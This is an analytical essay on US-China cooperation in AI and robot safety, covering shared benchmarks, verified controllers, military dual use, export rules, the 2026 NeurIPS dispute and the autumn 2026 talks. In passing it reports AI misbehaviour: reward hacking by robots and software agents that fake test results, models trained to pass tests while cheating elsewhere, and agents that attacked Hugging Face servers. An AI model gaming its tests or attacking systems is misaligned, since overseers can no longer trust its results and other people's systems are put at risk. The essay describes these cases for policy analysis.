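The two sides can share safe RL benchmarks fairly easily. Both have had the code for years, and the simulated robots contain no factory's secrets. The main danger is tampering. If someone changed the code so that only collisions above half a metre per second counted, every algorithm trained on it would learn that slower collisions carry no penalty. Two laboratories could detect this by running the same saved policy from the same starting positions and comparing the penalties recorded. A benchmark built from real industrial data would be harder to share. DeepThermal's records came from working power stations, and an attacker could learn from such data how a plant responds near its limits.

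Robot safety standards also pass, but companies and governments may push for rules that suit their own products. A rule that every warehouse robot must carry lidar, a laser distance sensor, would help Chinese companies, which are very strong in lidar. A rule that the robot must stop before it touches anyone would let each company choose its own sensor. This is one reason to state protocols in terms of outcomes, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest. They mention Chinese attempts to gain an advantage through telecommunications standards, but consider such misuse the exception.

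It is harder to judge whether the two sides can share test sets for reward hacking, but they can share a set for simulated robots. It might include a robot that rescans one box all day, or a robot arm that learned to push a can, with the can replaced by a full cup. Each task would have a visible reward and a hidden score that measures what the designers want, as in *AI Safety Gridworlds*.

The case for sharing is weaker for leading software agents. A fix for reward hacking also improves the product, because an agent that stops faking its test results gets more real work done. The most informative cases probably come from companies' own training runs, which they keep secret. A developer who has the test questions can also train a model to pass them while it still cheats elsewhere. The two sides could instead share the types of loophole and the scoring software, keep the questions private,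 and exchange results. Bucknall and colleagues cite early evidence that a secure test environment can keep test data private.

A verified safety controller is a filter with a mathematical proof that the machine will stay within its limits. Verification is one of the areas Bucknall and colleagues favour, but they mostly mean checking claims a developer has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used. A proof about a real drone contains its equations of motion and the limits of its motors. An opponent who knew that the drone always keeps 2 metres from obstacles might trap it by surrounding it with obstacles.

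The general theorems and the proof-checking software contain none of this information. Bucknall and colleagues describe a useful precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons.

### Why safe drones are a military problem

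Suppose a delivery drone has a 5% chance of crashing on each flight, and a safety filter cuts this to 1%. After ten flights per drone, a company that started with 100 drones would have about 60 left without the filter and 90 with it. An army with the same fleet would also save about 30 drones, because the filter works the same way whatever the drone carries.

Some of the mathematics has military roots. In the 1950s, Rufus Isaacs at the RAND Corporation studied pursuit games, in which one player tries to catch another. Reachability analysis, which the Tsinghua group uses to keep cars away from obstacles, grew partly out of that work. Calculating which states lead a car to a collision is similar to calculating when a missile can hit an aircraft.

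Both countries' armed forces are interested in this research. Since 2014, the US Air Force has fitted F-16 fighters with what is in effect a shield, which takes over when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and has saved several pilots. In China, the safe RL survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues focuses on ground vehicles and drones. It comes from the National University of Defense Technology, which answers to the Central Military Commission. An American who helped improve those methods would have little idea which machines they would end up in.

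The difficulty is smaller for kinds of safety that have less military value. An army values limits that keep a robot intact as much as a delivery company does, but it has less use for a cap on how hard a gripper may squeeze a hand, or for a kitchen robot that notices an oil bottle beside the stove. Joint work on household robots therefore seems less risky than joint work on collision avoidance. It still carries some risk, because improvements in recognising people, made to help robots avoid them, could also help robots find them.

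### The case against cooperation

Critics can extend the dual-use argument to research that involves no secrets. Unreliability is one reason armies hesitate to use autonomous machines, so safety research may make them more willing to do so. Even a well-intentioned partner in China may have no choice about what happens to shared material, because the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work.

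Talks can also replace action. A government may get credit for signing a statement about red lines without changing any company's behaviour, and signed commitments can go unfulfilled, as the Seoul safety commitments reportedly have among Chinese signatories. Chinese researchers also have reason to be cautious, because a project that depends on American money, software or conferences can end when the US government changes its restrictions.

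The most awkward objection for supporters of a formal programme is that researchers already publish most of what is safe to share. Without any agreement, researchers in Beijing obtained CPO and researchers in California obtained the Tsinghua group's reachability method. A formal programme might therefore add little except access to sensitive unpublished work.

This objection is persuasive for controllers, because the gain from developing them jointly would rarely justify the risk. It is weaker for standards, tests and accident reports. Publication spreads algorithms, but it doesn't produce an agreed measure of safety, and companies have little reason to publish their accidents. Robots also cross borders, so if a Unitree humanoid falls on someone in Michigan because of a faulty joint, the factory in Hangzhou and the owners of every other robot of that model need to know.

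### Lists, licences and visas

American restrictions depend heavily on where a Chinese researcher works. The Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods, software or technology without a licence. The department added the National University of Defense Technology in 2015, and the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Beijing Institute of Technology in 2020. Researchers at all three have published on safe RL. American export rules exempt published research, so an engineer in Michigan can read a paper from the Harbin institute and use its algorithm, but might need a licence to send the institute unpublished control software.

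Restrictions apply to people as well as goods. A 2020 presidential proclamation bars Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they have ties to organisations that support "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users. In December 2024, the two governments renewed their science and technology agreement for five years but limited it to basic research. The agreement could cover a theorem about barrier functions much more easily than a safety filter for a particular drone.

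Chinese rules put more emphasis on data. The Data Security Law of 2021 tightened control over "important data", and companies may have to pass a government security assessment before sending such data abroad. Records from a power station could well qualify. In 2023, China widened its counter-espionage law to cover any documents or data related to national security and interests, which is vague enough to make careful researchers hesitate to share material. Since the same year, exporters have needed a licence for certain high-performance drones and parts.

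Simulated robots and published mathematics largely avoid these rules, which is another practical reason to start with benchmarks.

### A boycott over a conference handbook

In March 2026, an error about sanctions disrupted NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, where *SafeVLA* had appeared the year before. On 23 March, the conference published a handbook that barred submissions from sanctioned institutions and linked to a US Treasury search tool. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* explains that the tool covers more restrictions than the conference has to follow. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the tool includes dozens of Chinese entities, among them the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. The Treasury had listed those two companies to stop Americans from investing in them, a restriction that does not govern whether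 their engineers may publish papers.

Chinese institutions reacted within days. The China Computer Federation urged researchers to stay away unless the rule changed, and senior researchers resigned from their roles, as Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), a government-affiliated body, accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony into academic exchanges", in the words of Yicai Global's *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization*. CAST also stopped paying for travel to NeurIPS and said it would no longer count papers from the 2026 conference when assessing researchers for funding. At least six scholars publicly turned down invitations to help run peer review, according to WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics*.

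On 27 March, the organisers apologised, blamed a misunderstanding with their lawyers and replaced the link with one to a narrower list. The organisers still have to obey US sanctions because the foundation behind the conference is under US jurisdiction. WIRED reported that it was unclear whether CAST would reverse its decision. NeurIPS 2026 opens in Sydney on 6 December.

The correction removed most of the legal problem. But if CAST has kept its rule, a young researcher in Beijing with a good paper on safe exploration still has a reason to submit it somewhere other than NeurIPS, even though the conference would accept it.

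Similar disputes have ended quickly. In 2019, the IEEE barred employees of the Chinese company Huawei from reviewing papers, then lifted the ban within a week. In 2004, according to The Transmitter, the US Treasury dropped a ruling that would have forced journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries. Both restrictions turned out to be narrower than people had first feared, but by then they had already eroded some trust.

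### The talks of autumn 2026

Governments have cooperated on AI much less than researchers have. Bucknall and colleagues list a dedicated AI meeting in Geneva in May 2024 and an agreement six months later that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Official talks gained pace in September 2026, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan on the 20th and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The talks left out American controls on chip exports, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). China's official account, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), described the exchanges as candid and constructive.

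Later that week, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports that China then called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

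Bessent gave more detail on 10 November, saying he expects the two sides to share methods of testing models and set up the alert channel (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Both ideas resemble the shared protocols rated as fairly safe by Bucknall and colleagues, who suggest starting with a common definition of an AI incident. A week later, however, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* pointed out that no public statement had specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

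The presidents met again in Shenzhen, which hosted the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit on 18 and 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). On 24 November, the Chinese news site Caixin published an opinion article by Gilad Abiri arguing that the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system. The article still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November, so it isn't clear that officials had held it by then.

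None of these public accounts mentions robots. The agenda covers large models and their failures, so the engineers who have cooperated longest have had little to do with the official talks so far.

### Words that can mislead negotiators

The two governments use different names for what they agreed in September. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", and China's State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, but most researchers use the word for machines far more capable than people, so someone reading the American text literally could conclude that it covers no existing machine.

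Other terms could cause more trouble because both sides think they understand them:

| Term | One meaning | Another meaning | What a shared glossary should settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anquan* (安全) | Protection against accidents | Protection against attackers or political threats | Which harms the text covers |
| *Kekong* (可控, controllable) | People can correct or stop the machine | The country doesn't depend on foreign suppliers | Who controls what |
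| *Duiqi* (对齐, alignment) | The system does what people intend | The system follows official values, or matches words to images | Whose intentions count, and how to measure them |
| *Shikong* (失控, loss of control) | A vehicle stops responding | An AI system escapes its operators | Which behaviours trigger a report |
| Verification | Proof that a controller stays within limits | Inspection to see whether a state keeps an agreement | Which of the two the parties promise |

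The word "controllable" has already caused a dispute. In 2014, Chinese regulators told banks to buy "secure and controllable" technology. American companies took this as an instruction to buy Chinese products, and after protests China suspended the rules in 2015. A related phrase, *zizhu kekong* (自主可控), means technology that China can make and maintain without foreign help. Its literal translation is "autonomous and controllable", which a robot engineer would take to mean a machine that drives itself and follows commands. ChinaTechNews.com quotes Bessent on "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", and Xi also calls for human control. They may well agree on this, but they could sign the same sentence about "controllable AI" and expect different things from it.

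Employees of Chinese technology companies also use *duiqi* to mean making sure that colleagues agree on a plan. The English word "verification" is vaguer than its Chinese equivalents. Chinese engineers normally call a proof about software *yanzheng* (验证), while diplomats call arms-control inspection *hecha* (核查). An American offer of "joint verification research" could mean a mathematics workshop or a visit to a data centre, and a Chinese official would respond very differently to each.

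Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, argues in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What will the November China–US AI dialogue discuss?") that the two sides must first decide what counts as a major risk and as severe *shikong*. They would then have to settle which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to include, and what happens if someone fails to report.

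How the two sides define the problem affects which errors a shared channel would cover. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?"), a commentary by Wang Zhiyuan, retells a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot in the spring of 2026. The chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese cargo ship as carrying nuclear components to Iran, and special forces were preparing to board the ship when a senior analyst rejected the finding. The chatbot had not escaped human control, so a channel limited to *shikong* ("loss of control") would not cover this error, even though it could have led to a military clash.

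The commentary also mentions AI agents that attacked the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. That was a loss of control in the alignment sense, but it isn't obvious that China would have a right to hear about it. The third case, the humanoid that falls on someone in Michigan, is an *anquan* problem in the most ordinary sense, but it would fall outside the channel if that is only for serious threats to national security. Wang reports that the two sides have not agreed on who decides whether a threat is that serious, and that China objects to a threshold set by one side alone.

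### What a shared test would have to specify

Engineers can agree on a word and still measure it differently, so they would need shared tests as well as a glossary. One algorithm in Ma and colleagues' tests met its limit on average but broke it in almost half of the episodes. A shared test therefore has to state the limit's size and its form, such as whether it applies to the average or to each episode. It also has to specify the exact simulator version, the cost function and the number of runs.

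A shared test for reward hacking also requires someone to write a hidden score that represents what people want, and both sides to agree on a base policy for comparison. The warehouse robot that delivers 45 parcels an hour between belt tricks is reward hacking when compared with one side's old program, which delivers 50, but not when compared with the other side's, which delivers 40.

Once those choices are settled, the two sides could save a lot of work by sharing tests. If a laboratory in Shanghai and another in Pittsburgh used the same robot, software, tasks and definition of an injury, each could do half of the about 3,000 injury-free runs needed to show an injury rate below 1 in 1,000. Neither would have to show the other how the robot's controller works, but each would have to trust the other to report every injury.
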